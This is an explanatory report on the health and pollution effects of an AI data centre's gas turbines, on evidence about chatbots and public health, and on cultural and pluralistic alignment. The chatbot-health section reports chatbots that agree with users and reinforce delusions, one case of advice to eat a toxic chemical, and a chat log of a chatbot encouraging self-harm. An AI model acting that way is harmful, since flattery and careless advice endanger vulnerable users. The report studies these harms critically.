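The national studies rely on models of ordinary power stations. Some data centres now have their own gas turbines, and in one case researchers have measured the pollution from space. The Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, gets power from turbines about 1.5 kilometres away in Southaven, Mississippi. The first turbines arrived in August 2025, and by July 2026 the site had about 1.8 gigawatts of capacity, more than the largest nuclear reactor in the United States.

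Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used a satellite that measures nitrogen dioxide over North America every hour of daylight. Nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides that turbines emit, irritates the lungs and helps form PM2.5 and ozone.

Memphis already had traffic, industry and other power stations, so a high reading in 2026 would not have shown that the turbines were responsible. Qiang and colleagues therefore compared the air within 5 kilometres of the turbines with the air over similar land 10 to 20 kilometres away. They called the difference the near-field excess. They then compared it with the excess at the same hour on the same date in the two previous years:

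increase = excess in 2026 − average excess in 2024 and 2025

Subtracting pollution levels in the surrounding area removes the effect of region-wide changes, such as a hot summer, and subtracting levels from the earlier years removes pollution that was already there.

From April to July 2026, the increase was about 49% of the earlier average level near the site. It was more than twice as large in August and September. A second satellite also detected the increase. No other location among the 656 urban areas that Qiang and colleagues examined had such an unusual rise in any year since 2020.

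Several other results suggest that the turbines caused the increase. It grew as more turbines arrived, extended downwind, and was strongest when light winds let the exhaust build up. Two nearby power stations would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they reported to produce it. The same comparison for 2025 against 2024, before the turbines came, showed no significant change. Traffic, weather or construction could not easily explain all of these results.

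About 116,000 people live in the hotspot, which Qiang and colleagues define as the area where nitrogen dioxide rose by more than a set amount. Two thirds of them live across the state line in Tennessee. Across the whole hotspot, 76% of residents are Black and 27% live in poverty. These figures differ sharply from the national pattern reported by Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, so an assessment of one site can't rely on national averages.

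The hotspot has no regulatory nitrogen dioxide monitor. The nearest recently active one is 25 kilometres away and had reported no 2026 data by May. The satellite measures all the nitrogen dioxide between the ground and the top of the lower atmosphere, so its data can show that pollution rose but not whether the air residents breathe exceeds the legal limit.

### How many deaths the turbines cause

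To calculate deaths, Qiang and colleagues estimated emissions from records of how long each turbine ran and typical emission rates for each model, rather than from the satellite readings. They arrived at 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. An air quality model then gave about 4.4 deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. The estimate covers only the PM2.5 that forms from nitrogen oxides, and leaves out soot, ozone and the direct effects of nitrogen dioxide, such as childhood asthma. Other models and assumptions give between 1.5 and 8.5 deaths a year.

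About 82% of the estimated deaths occur outside Mississippi, the state that authorized the turbines, with 35% in Tennessee and 47% in other states. Half occur more than about 150 kilometres from the site, because the particles take hours to form. People in the hotspot have the largest increase in nitrogen dioxide, but most of the estimated deaths are among people elsewhere.

The true number could be considerably higher. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used the same satellite to estimate emissions directly from the size of the plume. They calibrated their method on seven power stations with measuring equipment in their chimneys, and found average emissions of 870 kilograms an hour after February 2026, four times the figure Qiang and colleagues used. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, that would mean about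 18 deaths a year.

It isn't clear which figure is more accurate. Gas deliveries to the site support the lower one, since Qiang and colleagues calculate that the fuel would produce 181 to 309 kilograms an hour. But they had to assume how much pollution the turbines emit per unit of fuel, and their main check came from tests of two turbines in California. Gauld and colleagues had to multiply their satellite readings by 1.78 to match chimney measurements at other plants. Without that correction, their estimate would still have been 489 kilograms an hour. Testing the exhaust at Southaven could settle the question.

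Whether the turbines do more health damage than the grid depends on which pollutants are counted. Counting only nitrogen oxides, Qiang and colleagues find that a MWh from the turbines does about 3.6 times as much health damage as one from the regional grid. When they add soot and sulfur dioxide, the two are about equal, because the grid still uses coal. This comparison also relies on the lower emissions figure.

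### How a short stay changes the verdict on pollution controls

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) could prevent most of the damage at Southaven. It removes nitrogen oxides by mixing exhaust with ammonia and passing the mixture over a catalyst. Fourteen of the turbines have SCR. The others generate 78% of the electricity but emit 98% of the nitrogen oxides, and fitting SCR to them would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths.

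Mississippi did not require SCR on these turbines because it treated them as temporary. Under its rules, a turbine on a movable chassis that will stay for less than 12 months is a mobile source and does not need a power station permit. Federal standards also set weaker limits for turbines that stay up to 24 months. But a turbine can move to another site and keep running for decades. The company that leases out the Southaven turbines spreads their cost over 25 years in its accounts.

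For a new turbine, Qiang and colleagues divided the value of the health damage SCR prevents by the cost of installing and running it. A ratio above 1 means the benefits exceed the costs.

| Period counted | Damage counted | Benefits divided by costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | All states | 0.18 |
| 2 years | All states | 0.33–0.34 |
| 30 years | All states | 1.49–1.62 |
| 30 years | Mississippi only | 0.27–0.29 |

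SCR would have roughly these ratios if it cost $100 to install and $5 a year to run, and prevented $20 of damage a year. After one year, it would have cost $105 and prevented $20 of damage. At the 7% discount rate that Qiang and colleagues use, the benefits would take nine or ten years to catch up with the costs. Over 30 years, the benefits would be worth about $250 and the costs about $160.

If Mississippi counts only the damage within its borders, the yearly benefit falls from $20 to less than $4, which is less than the cost of running the equipment. SCR would then fail the test no matter how long the turbine stayed. A state that considered only its own residents and one short stay would reject a control that benefits the country as a whole. If regulators at every later site made the same calculation, the turbine might never get SCR.

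The result depends on how much the turbines emit. If Gauld and colleagues' figure is right and costs stay the same, the benefits of SCR would be about four times as large. They would still be less than the costs over one year, but would exceed them over two. Over 30 years, they would narrowly exceed the costs even if Mississippi counted only benefits within the state. Ignoring damage outside the state would then be a weaker excuse for leaving SCR out.

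Qiang and colleagues propose emission standards that follow a turbine from site to site, so that its first owner has to install selective catalytic reduction (SCR) however long the turbine stays at the first site. A federal rule that could do this went to the White House for review in October 2026. Qiang and colleagues suggest that, in the meantime, SpaceXAI run its cleanest turbines first and remove them last, which would need no new equipment.

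### The response from SpaceXAI and the regulators

The state says the temporary turbines were exempt from permits. In July 2026, however, its environmental commission barred new temporary turbines and set a deadline for each existing one to stop operating. SpaceXAI says it needs a year to remove them all, according to Campbell (2026) in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year*. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, has sued over the turbines under the Clean Air Act. In November a federal court refused to dismiss the case and confirmed that the NAACP has the right to bring it, according to Ireland (2026) in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*. The court has not yet decided whether SpaceX broke the law.

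SpaceXAI also plans a permanent power station with 41 turbines at the same site. The state's permit board upheld the station's permit after a two-day hearing in November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026). The permanent turbines must have SCR, and their limits add up to about 47 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. Gauld and colleagues found about 19 times that amount from the temporary turbines. The permit does not apply to the temporary turbines, so the difference does not mean that the company has violated it, but it does show how much cleaner the site could be.

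The order's deadlines could make the remaining fleet dirtier for a while. All the turbines with SCR must stop by the end of 2026, while most of those without it have deadlines between March and July 2027. Qiang and colleagues calculate that emissions per MWh of capacity still authorized will rise by about 16% in January 2027. They also predict that nitrogen dioxide near the site will fall clearly once the turbines without SCR leave, which anyone with access to the satellite data can check.

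## Public health effects of using AI systems

The power stations that supply data centres can make people ill whether or not those people use AI. Using AI systems can also improve or worsen people's health. A public health effect is a change in the rate or distribution of illness in a population.

PBS's *Using an AI chatbot for therapy or health advice* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who accidentally poisoned himself and became psychotic after ChatGPT suggested replacing the salt in his diet with a toxic chemical. This injury to one patient is part of a public health effect only if such advice makes poisonings more common.

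It may be impossible to identify the individual victims of a public health effect, as with deaths from air pollution. Who becomes ill can also change while the overall rate of illness stays the same. For example, in a country where the health ministry uses six languages, speakers of two might get treatment earlier while speakers of the other four get it later.

AI could affect a population's health in at least four ways. Conversations with chatbots may improve or worsen people's mental health. Advice from chatbots may lead people to see a doctor earlier or later than they otherwise would. False information from AI systems may lead people to refuse a vaccine or take the wrong medicine. Hospitals and insurers may also use AI to decide who gets care.

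Even small effects on individuals could add up when many people use the same AI system. *Emerging shadow health systems* (van Kolfschooten and Petročnik, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. A doctor who is wrong about a vaccine misleads only their own patients, but a widely used model could repeat the same mistake to millions of people. Correcting the model could also help all of them at once.

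### Who gets care

The best-known evidence that AI can distort who receives care comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), a study of software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra medical support. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs and used the prediction as a measure of need.

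Costs were a poor measure of need because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Among patients who scored just high enough to be selected automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Selecting equally sick patients at equal rates would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 18% to 47%. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the software to predict health as well as costs, the bias fell by 84%.

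The study measured which patients the software selected but not what happened to the others, so it does not show how many people became sicker because they were passed over.

Chatbots could create a different kind of inequality. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik argue that well-off people will consult a chatbot before they see a doctor, while people with poor access to healthcare will use it instead of seeing one. Only the first group would then have a doctor to catch the chatbot's mistakes. This is plausible, but people with poor access also have the most to gain, since they may otherwise get no advice at all. Whether speakers of the four languages without a telephone line would benefit depends partly on how good the chatbot's answers are in those languages.

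### Cases in the news and in medical records

Public debate about chatbots and health focuses mostly on suicide and delusions. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) reviews 71 news articles published between September 2025 and January 2026. The articles cover 36 cases in which someone had a mental health crisis around the time they were using a chatbot.

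The review reports that 57% of its cases were suicides, but it counted articles (35 out of 61), so a death that ten newspapers covered would count ten times. Most of the articles relied on chat logs or screenshots, and only one of the 61 cited police or medical documents. The searches combined names of chatbots with words such as "suicide" and "psychosis", so they could not find people whom a chatbot had helped. The review also does not give the number of users among whom the cases arose, so nobody can calculate a rate.

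News reports are still useful as an early warning. A chat log can show that a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves, which is a serious defect even if it happens rarely. Doctors' case reports include more medical detail and often give a more complicated picture. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors regarded the patient's chatbot use as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

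Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study, released in February 2026, of the records of nearly 54,000 patients in Danish psychiatric services. The researchers searched the clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found these terms in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 of them, the notes suggested that chatbot use might have done harm, most often by reinforcing delusions. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

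The 38 patients are about 0.07% of those in the study, but this is not the rate of harm. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so they probably missed many cases. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the findings "the tip of the iceberg". Staff may be more likely to record chatbot use when it features in a patient's delusions than when it helps. Some people may also have avoided psychiatric care because a chatbot helped them, and the study would not include them.

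Aarhus University acknowledges that the study does not establish a causal link. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which could strengthen a delusion, but someone who is becoming delusional may also spend more time talking to a chatbot because of the illness. Østergaard advises people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious, which seems sensible even without proof, since a psychotic episode can do lasting damage. There is also little research on whether chatbots have made psychosis more common. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 articles on such harms, of which only seven focused on delusions and psychosis.

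### Deaths that would happen anyway

The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 per 100,000. More than a billion people now use AI. If a billion users had the same suicide rate as the world as a whole, the expected number of deaths would be:

1,000,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 90,000 a year

Almost 250 chatbot users would be expected to die by suicide each day even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. The true number could be quite different, because suicide rates vary with age, sex and country, and users are not a random sample of the world's population. But many people who die by suicide will have used a chatbot in their last weeks, and some will have told it how they felt, whether or not its replies made any difference.

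If chatbots raised or lowered the suicide rate among a billion users by 1%, they would cause or prevent 900 deaths a year. That is far more than the 36 cases in the news, and newspapers could have printed the same stories whether the rate rose or fell.

We can make a similar calculation for young Americans. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) surveyed people aged 12 to 21 for the research organization RAND in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*. According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026), more than 5 million young Americans (13.1%) have sought mental health advice from AI, including 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21. The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 was 11 per 100,000 in 2021, according to *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Aubel, Lund and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, about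 550 of the 5 million would die by suicide each year. The real figure is probably higher, since people who seek mental health advice are more likely than others to be in distress.

A base rate gives the number of suicides to expect if chatbots have no effect, but it cannot rule out that a chatbot played a part in a particular death. A court could find that a chatbot played a part even if chatbots had no effect on the national suicide rate, or reduced it.

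Chatbot companies have far more information than journalists or hospitals. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people a week, according to *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal* (Gioino, 2026).

Diel and colleagues point out that OpenAI's figures come from its own automatic classifiers and that nobody outside the company has verified them. A classifier that wrongly flagged just 0.05% of 800 million users would produce 400,000 false alarms, a third of the reported total. It could also miss people who hint at their intentions without stating them.

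The count indicates how often ChatGPT has an opportunity to help or to do harm, but even a perfect count would not show whether the chatbot made these people more or less likely to harm themselves. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel told Gioino that nobody knows how much chatbots have helped people, and that most people who could benefit from mental health care do not receive any.

### Surveys of depression and AI use

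Surveys can include people whom hospitals and newspapers never hear about. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed a spring 2025 survey of 20,847 people. About 10% used AI at least once a day. Of these daily users, 32% had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 26% of everyone else.

After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, Perlis and colleagues found that daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A 29% increase in odds would raise a 26% chance of depression to about 31%, so the finding does not mean that daily users were 29% more likely to be depressed.

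The survey measured AI use and depression at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. Depressed people may turn to AI for support, or a third factor such as losing a job may increase both. Perlis and colleagues tested whether social media use explained the association and found that it did not. They also found that people who used AI several times a day were no more depressed than those who used it once a day, which gives little support to the idea that each additional use does harm.

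The purpose of use seems to matter more than the amount. In the American survey, personal use was significantly associated with depression, but use for work or school was not. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no association between depressive symptoms and overall AI use. Students who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for companionship had slightly more.

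But students who used AI for programming also had more symptoms, and that association was a little stronger than the one for companionship. Help with debugging is unlikely to make students depressed. More likely, the students who need the help differ from other students in ways the study did not measure, and the same could be true of those who use AI for companionship.

### Randomized trials

In a randomized trial, researchers assign chatbot use at random, so the groups should be similar in other respects and the comparison group provides a baseline. The results so far depend heavily on the kind of chatbot.

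The best evidence of benefit is for chatbots designed to provide therapy. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to an AI system called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list. Over 12 weeks, average scores on a 21-point anxiety scale fell from 7.2 to 6.3 with Kai but rose from 7.5 to 8.7 on the waiting list. Kai also did better than the waiting list on depression and well-being, though not on symptoms of trauma. Lonely students used Kai about twice as much as others.

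More than half of the two-point difference in anxiety arose because students on the waiting list got worse. If they would have got worse even without being put on a waiting list, preventing that is a real benefit. But waiting for treatment may itself discourage people, and the comparison would then overstate Kai's benefit. Anxiety rose by about as much in group therapy as on the waiting list, so Kai's advantage over group therapy may be due more to that particular course than to human therapists in general. The benefits for anxiety and depression were still present three months later, although about a third of the students did not complete the final assessment.

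Kai's developers also provided safeguards that most chatbots lack. Licensed clinicians reviewed signs of acute distress that the software flagged, and the trial excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders. The trial's results therefore do not show that a general-purpose chatbot would be equally safe or effective for someone with psychosis.

Trials of AI companionship have found little lasting benefit or harm. In a 21-day trial with 183 people, summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), chatting with an AI companion every day had no overall effect on loneliness compared with playing word games. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared relationship-seeking AI with relationship-avoiding AI. The relationship-seeking version improved people's mood during conversations, but this benefit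 faded, and after a month there was no detectable difference between the groups in emotional or social health. Both groups used AI, so the trial cannot show how either would have fared without it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and used software to block access. Most participants mainly used AI for practical tasks. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. They also met more people in person, but their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

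Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. This suggests that a chatbot can reduce human contact even for people who don't use it as a companion. However, participants knew they were giving up AI and may have made an effort to see people. The study also excluded people who were unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, and they may have been the most dependent on it.

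The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the experiment, but only 442 participants answered the follow-up survey. The trial also did not measure effects on the people whom participants contacted. A colleague who enjoys being asked for help may feel less lonely too, so the effect of AI on a whole population could be larger than its effect on users alone.

None of these trials could detect a change in the suicide rate. At 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, we would expect about 0.002 deaths among 625 people in two weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the rate, a trial would need to follow about half a million people for a year. It would be unethical to run a trial to find out whether a product doubles suicides, so evidence on rare and severe harms will have to come mostly from observational studies.

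### Advice on when to seek care

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 invented psychiatric cases to test chatbots on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The UK AI Security Institute, where two of the authors work, funded the study but did not conduct it. Two other authors work for Microsoft, which sells a health chatbot and paid for doctors and other clinicians to rate the cases.

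Each chatbot received one message with all the relevant facts and chose among four levels of urgency:

| Correct level | Chatbots chose correctly | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46% | 54% | Not possible |
| Within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Within 24–48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Immediately | 94% | Not possible | 6% |

The chatbots underestimated 23 of 415 emergencies, each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. They often detected that the person was getting much worse but gave too much weight to the absence of an obvious warning sign, such as suicidal intent. Some errors in the middle levels may reflect ambiguity in the cases, because any two clinicians agreed on a case only 63% of the time.

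The test had equal numbers of cases at each level, but emergencies are rare in everyday use. Suppose 10,000 people describe their symptoms to a chatbot, and 100 have an emergency while the rest need only routine care. At the rates in the table, the chatbot would underestimate five or six emergencies and tell about 5,300 people to seek help sooner than necessary. If many of them followed that advice, waiting times could rise for everyone, including people who had never used a chatbot.

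The number of people harmed would also depend on what users would otherwise have done. A chatbot that misses 6% of emergencies could save lives if people would have ignored a larger share without it, but could cause deaths if it replaced a nurse who would have missed only 2%.

These results also do not apply to every product or illness. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, underestimated 51.6% of emergencies in a set of mostly non-psychiatric cases. Real conversations may also be harder, because the test messages were typically more than 500 words long and included everything important. A frightened person might write one line and omit the decisive symptom.

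Tests of a chatbot's advice, however accurate, do not show what people do with it. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), people in one study reported following a chatbot's advice on matters such as health after talking to it for 20 minutes. Few studies follow users long enough to find out whether they became healthier. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 286 studies and found that only 149 collected data about people, rather than only rating a chatbot's answers. Half of these had about 100 participants or fewer.

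For misinformation, too, the main gap in the evidence is the effect on people's health. A researcher can count the false statements in a chatbot's answers about vaccines, but their effect on public health depends on how many people believe them, how that changes the number who get vaccinated, and what those people would have read elsewhere.

### Suicide rates and the 988 crisis line

The effect of chatbots on suicide is hard to infer from suicide rates. Suicide became less common among young Americans as chatbots spread, but the country's suicide crisis line also became easier to reach at almost the same time. The United States introduced 988 as a short number for the line in July 2022, four months before the launch of ChatGPT, and calls more than doubled.

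Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* reports on a *JAMA* study by Vishal Patel and colleagues. They used earlier trends to estimate how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide through 2024 without the 988 hotline. Actual deaths were 11% lower, a difference of more than 4,300.

Data on chatbot use and national suicide rates alone cannot show that chatbots saved these lives, because another cause, possibly the crisis line, may explain the fall in deaths. This problem is called confounding. The fall does not show that chatbots are harmless either. If the crisis line and other changes had reduced suicides by 14% while chatbots increased the remaining number by 3.5%, suicides would still have fallen by about 11%.

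Patel and colleagues therefore compared states. Suicides fell by 18% in the ten states where calls to the crisis line had grown most, and by about 11% in the ten where they had grown least. This is better evidence that the crisis line had an effect than the national trend alone, because chatbots were available in all the states. But Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American that states where more people used the line may also have invested more in other kinds of suicide prevention. The 11% fall in the states with the least growth suggests that something besides additional calls also reduced suicides, although Patel and colleagues found that leaving out the pandemic years did not remove the decline.

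A similar comparison for chatbots would need places or groups that gained access at different times for reasons unrelated to their mental health. The launch of ChatGPT Health might allow such a comparison, since OpenAI introduced it in the United States in January 2026 but initially excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Researchers could compare how emergency visits changed after the launch in the United States and in the excluded countries. They would still have to account for other differences between the countries and for the many Europeans who ask the ordinary version of ChatGPT about their health.

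### What surveillance would need

Public health surveillance is the continuous collection of data on illness and its possible causes. For chatbots, companies would first need to publish the number of users by age, sex, country and amount of use, so that researchers could calculate rates of illness for each group. A rate for all users could hide an effect on teenagers who talk to a chatbot for hours each day.

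Hospitals and coroners would also need a standard way to ask about chatbot use. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends that clinicians ask patients which models they use, how often and for what purpose. Researchers would need to ask people who are not in crisis too, for comparison. Suppose that 60% of people who had attempted suicide used chatbots every day. This would suggest a problem if 50% of similar people who had not attempted suicide did so, but not if 60% of them did. Researchers would also have to account for earlier mental illness, which could lead to both heavy chatbot use and a suicide attempt.

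With users' consent, researchers could link records of chatbot use to health records and see whether the chatbot use or the health problems came first. They could learn more when a company changes how its chatbot responds to people in distress. If the company introduced the change for a random half of its users first, independent researchers could compare emergency visits in the two halves. A billion users is enough to detect effects that no ordinary trial could, provided that enough of them agree to share their data. These studies should also record benefits, such as people seeking treatment because a chatbot encouraged them to.

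Such a system should monitor groups and not try to predict which individuals will die. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) quotes Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. If the system raised an alarm for each of those hundred people, more than 95 of the alarms would be false. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear the police or forced hospital treatment, and they might stop confiding in a chatbot for the same reason. The chatbot can still offer help to everyone who seems to be in distress without predicting who would otherwise die.

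The health ministry could do a smaller version of this surveillance when it launches its chatbot. It could introduce the chatbot to districts in random order and compare them with the districts still waiting. It could measure how long people with chest pain wait before seeing a doctor, how many emergency visits are unnecessary, and whether the results differ between the six languages. A country with a few million people would probably have too few suicides to detect a small change, so the ministry would have to combine its data with other countries' to find one.

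## What alignment with local culture and values means

Cultural alignment is how well a system's answers and conduct fit the knowledge, norms and values of a given community. It is hard to assess, partly because the ISO standards give little guidance on culture and partly because people use the term in at least four senses.

### Four meanings

A system can know facts about a culture, such as which foods people avoid during a fast. It can follow a community's manners and norms, for example by addressing an elder in the proper form. It can give answers that match the community members' values. Or the community can control the system, meaning its members decide how it behaves and can change it.

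*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides earlier research into work on language, cultural knowledge, social norms and values. These categories leave out control, which depends on who has power over the system, not on what it writes.

Suppose a woman asks the health ministry's chatbot whether the doctor should tell her elderly father that he has a fatal cancer. In her community, doctors usually speak to the family first, and most people consider this kind. The chatbot describes the custom accurately, and it is polite and approaches the subject of death indirectly, as people there expect. But it then says the doctor must tell her father at once, because every patient has a right to know. The chatbot's knowledge and manners fit the community, but its advice doesn't fit the community's values. Whether it should is a separate question.

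Even if the model company changed the advice to suit the community, the community would have no control over it, because the company could change it back the next month. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom gives a reason to care about this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) summarizes his view, the slave of a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could. A community is in a similar but much milder position if its chatbot fits its values only as long as a foreign company wants it to. People can stop using a chatbot, although that becomes harder if the ministry closes its telephone line.

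Some communities have chosen to control their own AI systems and data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own speech recognition for the Māori language and refused to hand its recordings to outside companies. But a small model that a community runs for itself could easily make more mistakes about medicine, or even about local history, than a large foreign one.

A developer who uses sacred texts as data to improve a model's skill in a small language could also offend the people who speak it. *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (2025) cites a study by Hutchinson of how AI researchers use these texts for tasks such as machine translation, often with little attention to what the texts mean to believers.

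Researchers measure several of these things under similar names. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) groups together 16 papers on compatibility across cultures. Some compare a model's answers with those of a population, some use cultural scenarios, and others study how to adapt a product to a place. An assessor therefore learns very little from a developer's report of good "cultural alignment" unless the developer says which of these it tested.

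### Who counts as local

The state is the most convenient unit because governments and surveys already use it. According to *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), studies of cultural values in AI often draw on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each country typically receives one score on each dimension. But the ministry's country has six languages, and some of them may have more speakers across the border. People who speak the same language may follow different religions. A grandmother and her granddaughter may share a country, a language and a religion and still disagree about who should decide on a patient's treatment.

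The philosopher Will Kymlicka's work helps explain why language is a poor guide to values. His *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism* uses the term "societal culture" for a shared language and the schools, courts, media and other institutions that operate in it. People who share a societal culture may be Muslims or atheists, farmers or lawyers, conservatives or socialists. Groups with different languages can also have similar values. Kymlicka reports that national minorities in Western democracies support liberal principles about as much as majorities do. Many French-speaking Quebecers, for example, want institutions that work in French but don't want a less liberal society. A chatbot for Quebec might therefore need to use a different language but not different values, and even a chatbot that serves one language group might need to allow for several sets of values.

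The philosopher Uma Narayan (1998), in *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History*, criticizes "cultural essentialism", the habit of treating each culture as fixed, uniform and sharply bounded. One of her examples is sati, the burning of widows, which many Indian communities never practised. It came to stand for Indian tradition partly through arguments between British officials and Indian elites. People with power also choose which changes to call a betrayal of the culture. Men who readily adopt foreign clothes and machines may still object that letting their daughters choose a husband is foreign.

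Narayan (2004), in *Undoing the 'package picture' of cultures*, warns that even feminists who try to take cultural differences seriously can end up repeating colonial ideas about "Western" and "non-Western" culture. A developer who instructs a model to "answer as a Japanese person would" similarly risks repeating a stereotype. The stereotype could even become truer if millions of people read in the model's answers what their own culture requires.

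Narayan's criticism applies to essentialist claims such as "In this culture the family decides." It still allows claims about a particular population at a particular time, such as "In 2026, 70% of adults in this district preferred that the doctor speak to the family first," which leaves room for the other 30%. Yao and colleagues try to make claims of this second kind. They recruited more than 150 people from each of four Asian countries, checked several signs of affiliation, including family background and self-description, and kept each person's answers separate. They also varied the groups they sampled within each country, for example by region in China and by ethnic group in Singapore. Their estimates of a community's values shifted when they included only some of its subgroups.

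Some critics doubt that researchers can capture culture this way. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) argues that culture depends on context and subtext, so researchers should study it where people live it. *Culture in the Code* (2026) objects to treating values as quantities for a system to optimize, and would instead ask how values emerge. These are good reasons to distrust a short questionnaire, but they help the ministry less with its immediate problem, because the chatbot will still answer the woman's question and somebody has to judge whether the answer was acceptable.

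### Three ways to handle disagreement

If members of a community disagree, a system cannot match all of them with one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a language model could reflect diverse values. Suppose that in the woman's community, 70% of people think the doctor should tell the family first, 25% think the doctor should tell the patient first, and 5% think the doctor should tell nobody.

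An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. If "significant" means at least 10% of the population, the chatbot would explain the arguments for telling the family first and for telling the patient first, but not those for telling nobody.

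A *steerably pluralistic* model gives an answer that faithfully reflects a chosen perspective, such as a religion, a philosophy or a national culture. If the woman says that her family follows a certain religious teaching, the chatbot gives an answer consistent with that teaching.

A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as the population does:

P(model gives answer *y* to question *x*) ≈ P(a member of the population gives answer *y* to question *x*)

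In 100 conversations, the chatbot would recommend telling the family first about 70 times, the patient first about 25 times, and nobody about 5 times. A model that always recommended telling the family first would agree with most people, but 30% of its answers would have to change to match the population. Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions because averages can mislead. For example, on a scale from 1 to 9, the average is 5 both in a community where everyone answers 5 and in one where half answer 1 and half answer 9.

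Copying the distribution would be absurd for medical advice, because what a dying man learns would depend on chance. The method suits other purposes, such as simulating how a population might answer a survey. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that such a model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to copy.

Giving a range of answers suits advice better, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. The model may present a fringe opinion as a serious alternative if the threshold is too low, or hide a minority's view if it is too high. Steering can give a person advice that fits her life, but a crude description of her group can turn into a stereotype, and someone still has to decide which perspectives the model should refuse to adopt.

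Researchers do not all mean the same thing by cultural alignment. Yao and colleagues define it as a match with the distribution of judgments in a community, while *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a common use of steering. The definition affects what counts as proof of alignment. As *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a change in a model's answers after someone names a group does not establish that the new answers represent the group faithfully.

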